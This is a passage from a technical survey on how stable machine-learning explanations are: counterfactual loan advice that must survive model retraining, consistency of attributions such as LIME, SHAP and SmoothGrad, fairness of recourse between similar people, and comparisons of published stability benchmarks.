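Because γ is often unknown in practice, Hamman and colleagues replace the subtracted term with the difference between the two points' scores, though they acknowledge that this version lacks the same guarantee. Their method T-Rex:I uses this version to adjust a counterfactual step by step. On HELOC, they retrained the network 50 times from different random weights. The closest counterfactuals had a validity of 38.8% and an L1 distance of 0.40 from the original points. T-Rex:I raised validity to 98.2% and the distance to 1.02. An earlier method, Stable Neighbor Search, was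 about as reliable at a distance of 1.20.

Hamman and colleagues also show that these results cannot extend to deliberate changes to the model, because for any single counterfactual, someone can build a new model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but rejects that counterfactual.

### Which update does the advice survive?

A claim that advice survives model updates means little unless it specifies the updates. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents a method, BetaRCE, that starts with this step. The bank first decides what kinds of update it expects, such as retraining on a resampled dataset. It then trains 32 models of that kind and counts how many accept the counterfactual. From this count, BetaRCE calculates a lower limit on the share of all such models that would accept it.

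If all 32 models accept, the limit is about 94% at a 95% confidence level. If one rejects, the limit drops to about 88%. A bank that wants a limit of at least 90% therefore has to keep searching until all 32 accept.

Stępka and colleagues criticise RobX for needing separate tuning for each dataset. In their HELOC test with resampled training data, RobX's validity was 81.4% or 95.7%, depending on how widely it spread its random points. BetaRCE's limits, however, no longer hold if the actual update differs in kind from the 32 models. When Stępka and colleagues tested such mismatches, validity dropped by up to 4 percentage points.

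Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far in *Robust to Which Model Change?* They trained neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals with six robust methods and two ordinary ones, and tested each counterfactual against 200 changed models, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included new random starting weights, resampled or deleted data, a different network design and small random shifts in the weights.

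Of the eight changes, small weight shifts had the least effect, altering 0.95% of the models' decisions on test data, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.92%. Methods that guarantee validity under small weight shifts thus protect against the mildest change. One of them, APΔS, had a validity of 94% under such shifts on a breast cancer dataset, but only 11% after retraining from new starting weights, which its guarantee did not cover.

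The averages over all eight kinds of change on HELOC show how much distance increases with reliability. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

| Method | Validity after the update | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Nearest approved record | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 |
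| RNCE, which certifies advice against small weight changes | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 1.37 |

RobX did best, although its inventors designed it for trees, not neural networks. Its validity was at least 99.4% on every dataset and for every kind of change. On HELOC, the strict threshold made the advice over 40% more demanding without making it more reliable. The nearest approved record also shows that distance alone does not make advice reliable. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test whether similar people receive similar advice, so their ranking does not measure L-stability.

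Published figures on this subject also need some caution. *RecourseBench* (2026), a project that reruns published methods, came within 15% of the original figure for 36 of 72 ROAR results and 17 of 36 Stable Neighbor Search results. ROAR is a method that prepares for the worst update within a fixed range. Its validity figures usually matched well, but its cost figures often did not. Some of the mismatches for Stable Neighbor Search arose only because the original figure was zero, so any deviation counted as a failure.

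*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the bank choose the level of reliability when it gives the advice. It trains a generator of counterfactuals once. A single setting then determines how high the average score from a group of models has to be, and the bank can change it without retraining anything.

### Attributions after a model update

An attribution does not name a target, so researchers cannot directly check whether it "still works" after an update. They instead compare the attributions the same person receives before and after. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, call consistency across updates "stability" and reserve "robustness" for cases where the model stays fixed. In their terminology, L-stability would be a form of robustness.

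Meyer and colleagues added random noise to the training data, retrained a neural network from the same starting weights and compared the three most important features for each person. On the HELOC dataset, both the features and the direction of their influence stayed the same for 7% of people with gradient saliency, 18% with LIME, 19% with Kernel SHAP and 90% with SmoothGrad. They suspect that SmoothGrad did best because of its averaging.

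The way the bank trains its model also matters. Meyer and colleagues derive a limit on how much gradients can change after an update. The limit is lower if the training data change less, if the model's score responds less sharply to its inputs, if training penalises large weights more heavily (weight decay), and if the network uses smoother units. On life expectancy data from the World Health Organization, the average change in the gradient after retraining was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with ten times that amount. Part of this drop may reflect smaller gradients, since weight decay tends to flatten the model. But weight decay also made explanations more stable when Meyer and colleagues compared only which features ranked highest, which does not depend on the gradients' scale.

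A model's smoothness is linked both to L-stability and to how much explanations change after retraining. If a model's gradient changes slowly from one applicant to the next, gradient saliency has a low L, and Meyer and colleagues found that explanations of models with less curvature also changed less after retraining. The link holds only for gradient-based attributions, and a bank can't rely on it to ensure that its advice still works after an update.

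People cannot always act on attributions that stay the same after an update, though Meyer and colleagues treat the lack of change as a sign that they can. If an update lowers everyone's score by 0.05 and changes nothing else, every gradient stays the same, but an applicant who raised her score from 0.41 to 0.52 on the old model now has 0.47 and gets another refusal. Conversely, an update can reorder the main reasons while her improved application still succeeds.

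### When advice can have both properties

For linear models, one recent method provably delivers both. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from the fact that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. They approximate the set of these models by an ellipsoid around the best one, and look for the closest counterfactual that every model in the ellipsoid accepts. For a linear model with weights θ and a required score t, a counterfactual c qualifies if

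θ · c − √(2ε · cᵀH⁻¹c) ≥ t.

Here ε is how much worse a model may fit than the best model, and H describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root acts as a safety margin, which is larger in directions where the data constrain the weights less.

Turbal and colleagues prove that if an applicant's features change by some distance, the counterfactual moves by at most that distance. This is because the points that all the models accept form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Two people's closest points in a convex region are never further apart than the people themselves, and the changes needed to reach those points never differ by more than that distance either. L is therefore at most 1, whether one compares the targets or the advised changes. The approved region is convex in the example with two features, but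 the lender that refuses medium-sized loans has two separate approved regions, and its advice jumps between them.

They also prove that the counterfactual gets strictly further away as ε increases, so protection against more models always costs the applicant more.

ElliCE keeps only part of this with neural networks. It freezes all the layers except the last and treats the last as a linear model. The advice works for every last layer in the ellipsoid, but ordinary retraining changes the other layers too. The accepted region also may not be convex in income, savings and debts, so the limit on L no longer holds. The limit also fails for a variant that makes the advice more realistic by choosing counterfactuals only from existing records. Two almost identical applicants can be closest to different records and so receive different targets, even though every model in the ellipsoid would accept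 both targets.

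## Why should similar people receive similar explanations?

Researchers give three main reasons for wanting stable explanations. An unstable explanation may be no use for people even slightly different from the person who received it, it may not reflect anything real, and it may be unfair. Each reason supports a slightly different requirement, and L-stability matches none of them exactly.

### Explanations that are supposed to hold nearby

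Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation valid around Anna should be roughly valid for Ben too, so a very different explanation for Ben conflicts with hers. This argument works best for LIME, whose weighted sum approximates the real score near the input. Suppose features are scaled from 0 to 1, and Anna's and Ben's weighted sums both predict the real score to within 0.01 for everyone within 0.1 of them. Anna and Ben have practically the same neighbours, so the two sums differ by at most about 0.02 for any of these people. Two sums that stay this close over an area of that size must have similar weights, with a distance of at most about 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 between the two lists. If the weights are further apart, at least one sum is off by more than 0.01 for some of the neighbours.

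The limit of 0.2 stays the same however close Anna and Ben are. Accuracy nearby therefore limits the total change in the explanation, which max-sensitivity measures, but not the stability ratio. Stability alone also does not make a simplified model a good substitute for the complex one. An explainer that gives everyone a weight of 0.5 for income is perfectly stable but may predict the model's scores very badly.

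Other explanations make narrower claims. A gradient gives the model's slope at one point, SHAP divides up one person's score, and a counterfactual explanation describes one other input that the model would approve. Whether Anna would have got the loan with an income of €2,700 does not depend on what the bank tells Ben. Even specialists are inconsistent about how much a local explanation covers. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) describes local explanations both as covering the neighbourhood of an input and as covering a single input and its output.

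How people use an explanation matters more than its formal definition. In the earlier example where the bank flags gaps between declared and recorded income, the gradient for the applicant at (0.50, 0.49) is correct. If she uses it to predict what happens when she declares 0.02 less, she predicts a score of −0.01. The actual score is still 0.01, because her declared income is now below her recorded income by the same amount that it was above it before. Anyone who uses a gradient to predict the effect of a change needs it to remain accurate for nearby inputs, so instability is a defect for that use.

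### Real patterns in the world

Hancox-Li argues that robustness matters to the extent that people want explanations to capture real patterns. An explanation can describe a lending model correctly without showing much about why some borrowers repay and others don't. People who also want to learn that need evidence that the explanation is not an accident of the method that produced it.

The argument is based on an idea from the philosophy of science, often credited to the biologist Richard Levins, that a result is more credible if several partly independent methods lead to it. The result then doesn't depend on the assumptions of any one method, and it is less likely to be wrong. If a method has three steps and each independently goes wrong 10% of the time, the method goes wrong about 27% of the time, but two independent methods of this kind both go wrong only about 7% of the time. Finally,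 a result that stays the same when the data shift slightly is safe from small errors in the data.

Hancox-Li applies this to the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in LIME and SHAP, and draws three consequences:

- Measurements have limited precision, so a small error in Anna's recorded income could change her explanation completely.
- A complex model normally treats neighbouring inputs alike, so very different explanations raise doubts about whether the explainer has captured the model at all.
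- Similar events in the world usually have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems, so unstable explanations probably do not reflect real patterns.

The point about precision is the most convincing, and it applies even if nobody cares about wider patterns. The other two points depend on how smooth the model and the world are. Chaotic systems are an exception, and so are the many ordinary rules that have thresholds. If a subsidised loan is open only to people who earn less than €2,403 a month, Anna qualifies and Ben does not, so correct explanations of their cases have to differ.

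### Equally accurate models and moral hazard

Much of Hancox-Li's paper concerns a different kind of instability, which arises because different models can be almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this model multiplicity the Rashomon effect. Hancox-Li cites a study of the COMPAS data by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, who found that among such models, criminal history mattered less in those where race mattered more. A single model in which race is unimportant therefore does not show that race is unimportant in the data.

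This freedom creates a moral hazard. A bank can choose the model whose explanation customers and regulators will like best, perhaps one that gives little weight to gender, and still describe that model truthfully. Refused applicants are likely to take the explanation as a justification, without knowing that a hundred other models might have refused them for other reasons. Hancox-Li also describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani with a model that decides on bail. Participants found explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable, although all the explanations described the same model about equally well.

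Rudin sees the variety of good models as an advantage, because experts can add sensible constraints without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li accepts this where the experts are trustworthy, but doubts that their knowledge will usually narrow the choice to one model. The organisation still has to choose among the remaining models, and it has an interest in the result.

L-stability does not remove this hazard, because it is measured for one fixed model. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and two linear models predict repayment equally well. One gives income a weight of 0.6 and savings 0.1, and the other has the weights reversed. Gradient explanations have an L of zero for both models, but the bank can still choose whether to give income or savings as the main reason by choosing the model. Instability adds another opportunity for abuse. If a €5 difference in income changes the main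 reason, the bank can pick the reason by deciding how to round Anna's income. Deliberately manipulated counterfactuals are a more serious version of the same problem.

Hancox-Li's argument applies only where someone needs the explanation to reflect the world. It does not cover a bank that only wants to document how its current model reached a decision, or an engineer who wants to check that the model's arithmetic works as intended. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar exception for debugging, where an explanation should trace every influence on the output, including noise that matters for one input but not for its neighbours. Hancox-Li limits the exception to checking the existing model. An engineer who wants to improve the model has to decide which features to combine or what data to collect next, and accidental patterns are a poor guide to those decisions.

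### Fairness in decisions and in explanations

The fairness argument is that unequal explanations can be unequal treatment. *FaiR-N* (2020) gives the example of a woman and a man with similar features who are both refused a loan. To get the loan, she has to earn $10,000 more, while he has to earn only $5,000 more. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, bases the requirement that explanations be continuous directly on the idea that similar users should have similar options for recourse.

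The standard definition of individual fairness covers decisions only. It comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared at a conference in 2012. They require that any two people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Here M(x) lists the probability of each possible decision for person x, D is the distance between two such lists, and d is the distance between the two people. If the bank approves Anna with probability 0.40 and Ben with probability 0.45, D is 0.05, and the condition holds only if the distance d between Anna and Ben is at least 0.05.

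Probabilities are essential to this definition. With a fixed cut-off at 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.499 is certain to be refused and one who scores 0.501 is certain to be approved, so D is 1 even though the two may be almost identical. A bank could meet the condition by drawing lots with odds that change gradually, or by giving everyone the same odds. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule most useful to the decision-maker among the rules that meet the condition.

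The formula for individual fairness closely resembles the one for L-stability, and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) writes it with a constant L. But individual fairness compares decisions instead of explanations and covers all pairs of people instead of only close neighbours, so either property can hold without the other.

Suppose the bank that compares declared and recorded income checks each applicant with probability equal to the gap |x₁ − x₂|. The probabilities for two applicants never differ by more than about 1.41 times the distance between them, so the bank satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition if d is that multiple of the distance. Yet the two mirror-image applicants from the earlier example have the same 1% chance of a check and opposite gradient explanations. Conversely, a linear model with a fixed cut-off gives everyone the same gradient explanation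 but makes opposite decisions about near-identical people on either side of it.

Dwork and colleagues prove that any further processing of a fair decision is also fair, provided the processing uses only the decision. The proof does not cover explanations, because an explainer also uses the person's features and can treat two people differently even when their decisions are identical. The principle extends to explanations only if the explanation itself counts as part of the treatment. Counting it is reasonable when the explanation determines how much work a person has to do, and less obviously reasonable when it only satisfies their curiosity.

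### Who decides which people are similar?

Both conditions require a distance between people that they don't define. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying this distance is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They note that credit scores already serve as a rough measure of similarity in lending. They also suggest asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of people and estimating the remaining distances from the answers.

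Critics doubt that this is practical. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the principle with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, but points out that similarity means different things in different contexts and that policymakers would struggle to put it into a formula. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same question and mentions Ilvento's proposal to let a human arbiter judge similarity.

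With L-stability, whoever scales the features usually decides who counts as similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that in many realistic cases a fair distance will not be a simple function of the features. Suppose two applicants are equally reliable, but one has spent three fewer years in their current job because they took time off to care for a child. A regulator might consider them similar, but they are not neighbours in the bank's data, so a test of L-stability never compares their explanations. A low L shows fairness between similar people only if the distance reflects the similarities that matter.

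### Comparing a person with their counterfactual self

One way to avoid needing a general measure of distance between people is to compare each person with a version of themselves from another group. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) defines recourse as fair to an individual if it would have taken them the same effort had they belonged to a different protected group, such as another sex or nationality.

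The comparison requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others and on unobserved background factors. An analyst first infers a person's background factors from their features, then changes their group and recalculates all the features that depend on it. The result is the person's "counterfactual twin". If r(v) is the cost of the cheapest successful change for person v, the unfairness of recourse is the largest value of

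|r(v) − r(twin of v)|

over all the people in the dataset and all their twins.

Fair decisions do not guarantee fair recourse in this sense. Suppose a bank requires an income of €3,000, and incomes in one group are twice as spread out around that figure as in the other. Someone who earns €2,500 in one group would earn €2,000 in the other. The bank would refuse them either way, but they would need a raise of €500 in the first group and €1,000 in the second. This advice is stable, with L equal to 1, because the required raise falls by €1 for every extra €1 of income. The gap in advice is consistent with L-stability because the two incomes are also €500 apart. Von Kügelgen and colleagues object to the gap because only group membership produced that difference in income.

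They also tested the criterion on Adult, a dataset on the work and income of more than 45,000 people. They chose 80 people with unfavourable predictions, ten from each combination of sex, age group and nationality, and compared each with seven twins. Recourse costs differed by 24.32 on average and by up to 61.53. The largest gap was between an older woman from outside the United States, who worked 25 hours a week, and her twin, an older American man. The method recommended that she work 92 hours a week, at a recourse cost of 67.0, and that he get a professional degree, at a recourse cost of 5.5.

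These figures depend heavily on the units. The 67.0 is the number of extra weekly hours, while a professional degree counts for about 6, so the figures are a poor guide to which person has the harder task. The difference in the kind of advice is more informative. The analysis also relies on an assumed causal model, which nobody can check by observing a twin.

Recourse is fair to individuals if the model uses only features that group membership does not influence and if the same actions are available to everyone and equally difficult. In one simulation, restricting the model to such features reduced its accuracy from about 87% to 65%. Replacing the excluded features with the background factors behind them restored the accuracy, but the simulation used the true factors, which a real bank would have to estimate. In the income example, the bank could make recourse perfectly fair by changing its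 model only if the new model approved everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore also consider changes outside the bank, such as subsidies for the disadvantaged group.

Other work compares groups instead of individuals. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) measures how much extra effort a disadvantaged group needs for recourse, and counts a gap in that group's favour as zero. Such averages can hide unfairness to individuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that two groups can need the same average effort for recourse even if every person would have needed a different amount had they belonged to the other group.

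### Does robust recourse lead to fairness?

Some research on recourse requires advice to work for everyone similar to its recipient. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a customer who saves the amount the bank asked for, but whose working hours have meanwhile fallen slightly. They prove that the advice requiring the least effort always fails for someone arbitrarily close to its recipient, provided mainly that larger changes take more effort and that people can also make smaller versions of any change. If Anna's advice worked for everyone close to her, it would work for someone slightly further from approval. Anna could then do slightly less than the advice requires and still succeed, so it would not be the advice requiring the least effort.

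Advice that works for all of Anna's neighbours also limits how much their costs can differ. If the advice costs 0.3 and everyone has the same options at the same cost, each neighbour's lowest cost is at most 0.3 and differs from Anna's by at most 0.3. Their lowest-cost advice may still be quite different from hers.

*Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) connects this kind of robustness to individual fairness by setting the distance between protected groups to zero. A person's counterfactual twins then fall within even the smallest neighbourhood around them, so robust advice has to work for all of the twins. Setting this distance to zero would also make L-stability much stricter, because two COMPAS defendants who differ only in recorded race would have to receive identical explanations whatever the value of L.

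In simulations with several kinds of model, ordinary recourse produced a largest gap in cost between a person and their twin of 0.55 to 3.4 times the average cost. Robust recourse without the changed distance still left large gaps, while Ehyaei and colleagues' version reduced them to zero in every case. Robustness therefore leads to fairness only because the distance already treats the groups as equal.

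Their method also makes recourse equal by requiring more of people who were better off, without helping those who were worse off. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the change required of each person approaches the change required of their worst-off twin. In the example with the €3,000 requirement, the person who needs €500 more and the twin who needs €1,000 more would both have to earn €1,000 more.

### How people react to inconsistent explanations

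Experiments suggest that people treat inconsistency as a warning sign, at least when they can see it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a fictional language model. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But when the explanation of an incorrect answer contradicted itself, they relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or absent. Only three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers had such contradictions, which arose naturally, so other features of those questions may account for part of the effect.

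This is a reason to be careful about treating stability as a goal in itself. If contradictions help people notice that a system is unreliable, making its explanations more consistent without improving the system removes a useful warning. Contradictions within one answer are also much easier to notice than differences between two people's letters, since Anna normally doesn't see Ben's.

Poor explanations can reduce trust even when users see no contradiction. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations with low faithfulness reduced users' trust in a classifier of middling accuracy, while more faithful ones had no significant effect. Hancox-Li reports that Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that let people explore several explanations of the same model, and that most users did not trust it. Showing people several explanations may be more honest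 than choosing one for them, but it does not necessarily reassure them.

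## How stable are the explanations in common use?

Popular explainers often give clearly different explanations for nearly identical inputs. Researchers agree much less about which explainers are least stable, because the ranking changes with the measure, the data and perhaps the software.

### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explainers. Four use the model's internals: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons in each layer. The other three, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and measures how far the score drops.

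They began with standard datasets from the public UCI repository and with random forests, which combine many decision trees. In these tests they used only LIME and SHAP. The sample was 200 test records per dataset according to the paper's text, but 100 according to the chart's caption. In an example from the Boston housing data, two almost identical records received considerably different attributions. For COMPAS, they explained a logistic regression and looked for the pair of test records with the largest stability ratio.

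Next they explained a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Adding a little random noise to a digit barely changed the network's confidence, but it did change the explanations, dramatically for LIME and occlusion. They then searched for the worst neighbour of each digit in a sample. These neighbours significantly affected all the explainers, LIME most of all. For images, LIME scores whole patches of pixels and keeps only a few of them, which makes it especially sensitive to small changes.

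The last test used photographs from ImageNet and a large image classifier, ResNet. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an altered version that looks the same to a person. The classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which shows how much each pixel matters, was very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most of the explainers were not robust, and that methods that alter the input were less stable than gradient-based ones. Gradient-based methods can still be unstable, as saliency was for the dog photograph.

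The uneven search budget probably doesn't explain this ranking. LIME and SHAP got the shorter search, which usually finds a lower maximum, so if anything it made them look more stable than they are.

LIME's random sampling has the opposite effect. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same digit differ by 0.05. A neighbour at a distance of 0.01 then has a ratio of about 5, even if the change to the digit makes no difference. The search for high ratios also favours neighbours for which the random difference happens to be large. Differences in scale between the explainers may also have distorted the comparison.

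The experiments were small, and they included only a few ImageNet photographs because the search was so slow on that dataset. The search was also for the worst case, so it can show that an explanation changes sharply somewhere near an input, but not how often two ordinary applicants like Anna and Ben would receive different reasons.

### Change relative to the model's behaviour

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* objects that the 2018 ratio ignores the model's internal workings. It also points out that the ratio assumes the model treats similar inputs the same way. If the model treats them differently, faithful explanations should differ too.

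The paper proposes three alternatives. All of them start from the percentage change in the explanation,

P = ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖,

where the division is separate for each feature. They differ in what they divide P by:

- **Relative input stability** divides by the percentage change in the input, ‖(x − x′) / x‖.
- **Relative representation stability** divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation, ‖(g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)‖. Here g(x) lists the values that the neurons of a hidden layer compute for x.
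- **Relative output stability** divides by the change in the model's raw score before its conversion to a probability, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

Each measure takes the largest value over the neighbours with the same predicted class, and a higher value means a less stable explanation. The denominator has a small minimum to prevent division by zero.

Because the ratio uses percentages, it stays the same if an explainer multiplies all its attributions by ten or a bank records income in thousands of euros. When Anna's and Ben's attributions of −0.20 and −0.03 are swapped, P is 5.73. Their incomes differ by 0.21%, so the ratio is about 2,750 in either unit, whereas the 2018 ratio was 0.048 in euros and 48 in thousands.

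But percentages exaggerate changes in features that hardly matter. Almost all of the 5.73 comes from years in the job, whose attribution went from −0.03 to −0.20, a change of 567%. The attribution for income, Anna's main reason, changed by only 85%. If an attribution is zero, its percentage change is undefined.

Representation stability allows for a model that reaches the same decision through different internal computations. Output stability is for use when the analyst cannot see the model's internals. The earlier example of the bank that checks gaps between declared and recorded income shows how much the three measures can differ. The bank's model consists of two neurons that receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the applicants at (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) have exactly opposite gradients.

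| Measure | Change in explanation | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 2.83 | 0.0286 | 99 |
| Relative representation stability | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Relative output stability | 2.83 | 0, so the minimum applies | 2,830 with a minimum of 0.001 |

The representation measure gives a low value because the values inside the model flip together with the gradient. The output measure gives a huge value because the two applicants have the same score. Both gradients are correct, so here the output measure penalises an accurate explanation. The size of the penalty depends only on the minimum the analyst chose.

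The paper also tries to link the measures. If L₁ limits how fast the hidden layer changes with the input, relative input stability should be at most L₁ times relative representation stability, times a ratio of the sizes of the two lists. The published ratio is ‖g(x)‖ / ‖x‖, but the derivation leads to the inverse, ‖x‖ / ‖g(x)‖. In the example, L₁ is 2 and relative input stability is 99. The published ratio gives a limit of 0.04, while the inverse gives a limit of 99.

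The researchers trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on German Credit, COMPAS and Adult. They tested six explainers, along with random numbers as a control, on 100 records per dataset, each with 50 noisy neighbours. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average.

### The same measures, a different winner

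*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark by the same seven researchers and an eighth, has a very different result for SmoothGrad. The table shows scores for a logistic regression on the Framingham heart disease data, averaged over 1,000 test records. The scores are logarithms, and lower scores mean more stable explanations.

| Explainer | Relative input stability | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | −0.30 |
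| Gradient saliency | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.41 | 3.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.59 | 11.22 |
| LIME | 8.95 | 10.67 |
| SHAP | 9.64 | 11.73 |
| Random numbers | 11.76 | 15.47 |

SmoothGrad is close to LIME and SHAP in stability here, and far less stable than plain gradients. If the scores are natural logarithms, its relative input stability is about 1,500 times worse than that of plain gradients. With a neural network on the same data, Gradient×Input scored between 4 and 5, SHAP between 16 and 20, and LIME and SmoothGrad around 26 or 27.

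The logistic regression result is hard to explain. In this model, every gradient is a multiple of the same list of weights, and so is SmoothGrad's average of them. SmoothGrad should therefore be about as stable as gradient saliency. The gap probably comes from the software or the settings rather than the method. If so, a published ranking may reflect one implementation as much as the explainer.

*There is More to Attention* describes local surrogate stability, another way to take the model into account. It penalises a change in the explanation only if the model's behaviour has stayed the same, and explainers score well if their explanations change only when the output does. It would still penalise the explanations given to the applicants with opposite gradients, because their outputs are equal.

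### Neighbours that resemble real people

Random noise can produce people who could hardly exist, such as a 25-year-old who has spent 20 years in the same job. A model has no data on such people and may treat them erratically. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, therefore built neighbours that stay close to the actual data:

1. They sorted the records into clusters of about ten and picked the most central record of each cluster.
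2. For each test record, they found its cluster and chose at random one of the nearby central records, usually from the closest five.
3. They moved the numerical features a small part of the way towards that record, typically about 5%. Each categorical feature had a small chance of switching to that record's value.
4. They repeated this to get 100 neighbours and discarded any that received a different prediction.

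They then computed the average rank correlation between the attributions of the test record and those of its neighbours. A value of 1 means the features have the same order for the test record and all its neighbours. The score does not account for how far away the neighbours are, so it does not estimate L. Because it is an average, it describes what typically happens to people like Anna and Ben better than a worst case would. Vascotto and colleagues state that the score always lies between 0 and 1, but rank correlations can be negative.

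Explanations were more stable for these realistic neighbours than for neighbours with random noise. Tests with random noise may therefore overstate how much explanations differ between real people.

The study compared Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. Integrated Gradients was the least stable of the three on average on the Adult data, but not on every dataset. Vascotto and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and saliency as already known to be unstable, based partly on the 2018 experiments, so the study doesn't show how the three methods compare with those.

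They also combined the three explainers into one ranking of features and counted how many records scored at least 0.80. The table leaves out borderline records, which reached 0.80 but lay among records with lower scores.

| Dataset | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 79.1% | 15.3% |
| Adult | 63.4% | 29.5% |
| HELOC | 62.8% | 28.0% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 66.0% |
| Mushroom | 0.0% | 98.8% |

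The networks for the mushroom data were 100% accurate on the training records, so an accurate model does not guarantee a stable order of features. The figures also depend on the method of combining the explainers. The stable share for white wine rises from 7.5% to 56.5% when a plain average of the attributions replaces the combined ranking. Vascotto and colleagues think the 0.80 threshold was too strict for some datasets.

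On some datasets, unstable explanations coincided with uncertain decisions. Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset and checked where their predictions differed. On HELOC, the networks' predictions differed for 44% of the records with unstable explanations, compared with 18% of the others. On a dataset of dried beans, the two rates were practically the same.

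### Two measures from 2026

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, from February 2026, proposes a reliability index that covers several kinds of change, including noise in the input, duplicated features and model updates. For noise, it takes the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations of noisy copies, called the drift, and converts it into a score:

reliability = 1 / (1 + drift).

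A drift of 0 gives a reliability of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The index does not divide by the distance between the inputs, so it is closer to an average version of max-sensitivity than to the stability ratio. Like that ratio, it depends on the scale of the attributions.

In the main results, SHAP's drift under noise was 0.95 on brain recordings, 0.76 on movement data from smartphones and 0.98 on Norwegian electricity demand. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had drifts between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three datasets, which would make SHAP slightly more stable. But a separate test on artificial data ranked SHAP last, with a reliability score of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for DeepLIFT and 0.99 for Integrated Gradients.

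There are other reasons to be careful with these figures. One of SHAP's drifts under model updates is −0.29, although an average distance can't be negative. MCIR, the paper's own method, has a drift of exactly zero everywhere, but according to a note, this is true by construction and wasn't measured.

Reliability is a poor guide to usefulness. An explainer that always returns the same attributions had a perfect reliability of 1 over time, but its top-ranked features were worthless for prediction, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) of about 0. Gradient×Input had a reliability over time of 0.21, yet its top features gave an R² of 0.87.

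In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) studied a different problem, whether an explainer ranks features reliably when it explains the same input repeatedly. They ran each explainer 50 times per input and measured how much the results for different features overlapped. An explanation is "k-stable" if its top k features are all separated from one another by at least a set threshold, which is 0.9 by default on a scale from 0 to 1.

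If the results for two features follow bell curves of the same width, their averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart for a separation of 0.9. Suppose LIME gives Anna's income an average weight of −0.20 and her savings −0.18, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The averages are only two standard deviations apart, so the separation is about 0.81 and the bank can't be confident which feature counted more.

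Conti and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four datasets. SHAP generally did best, followed by LIME and then DiCE, a method that generates several different counterfactuals. With a random forest on data about customers who leave a company, SHAP had more reliably ranked features than LIME for all 50 inputs. SHAP's lead was smaller on heart disease data, where it did better for 64% of inputs, LIME did better for 26%, and the two tied for 10%.

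This does not measure L-stability, because Ben is not part of the comparison, but it helps in interpreting a stability ratio. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically the same attributions in every run, so random sampling could not explain a large difference between two applicants' SHAP explanations there. With LIME, random sampling might explain part of the difference.

A high separability score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Conti and colleagues point out that an explainer could return arbitrary numbers and still get the maximum score, provided it returned the same distinct numbers each time. A faithful explainer also gets a low score if two features are about equally important.

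### Which explainers are the most stable?

| Study | What it compares | More stable | Less stable |
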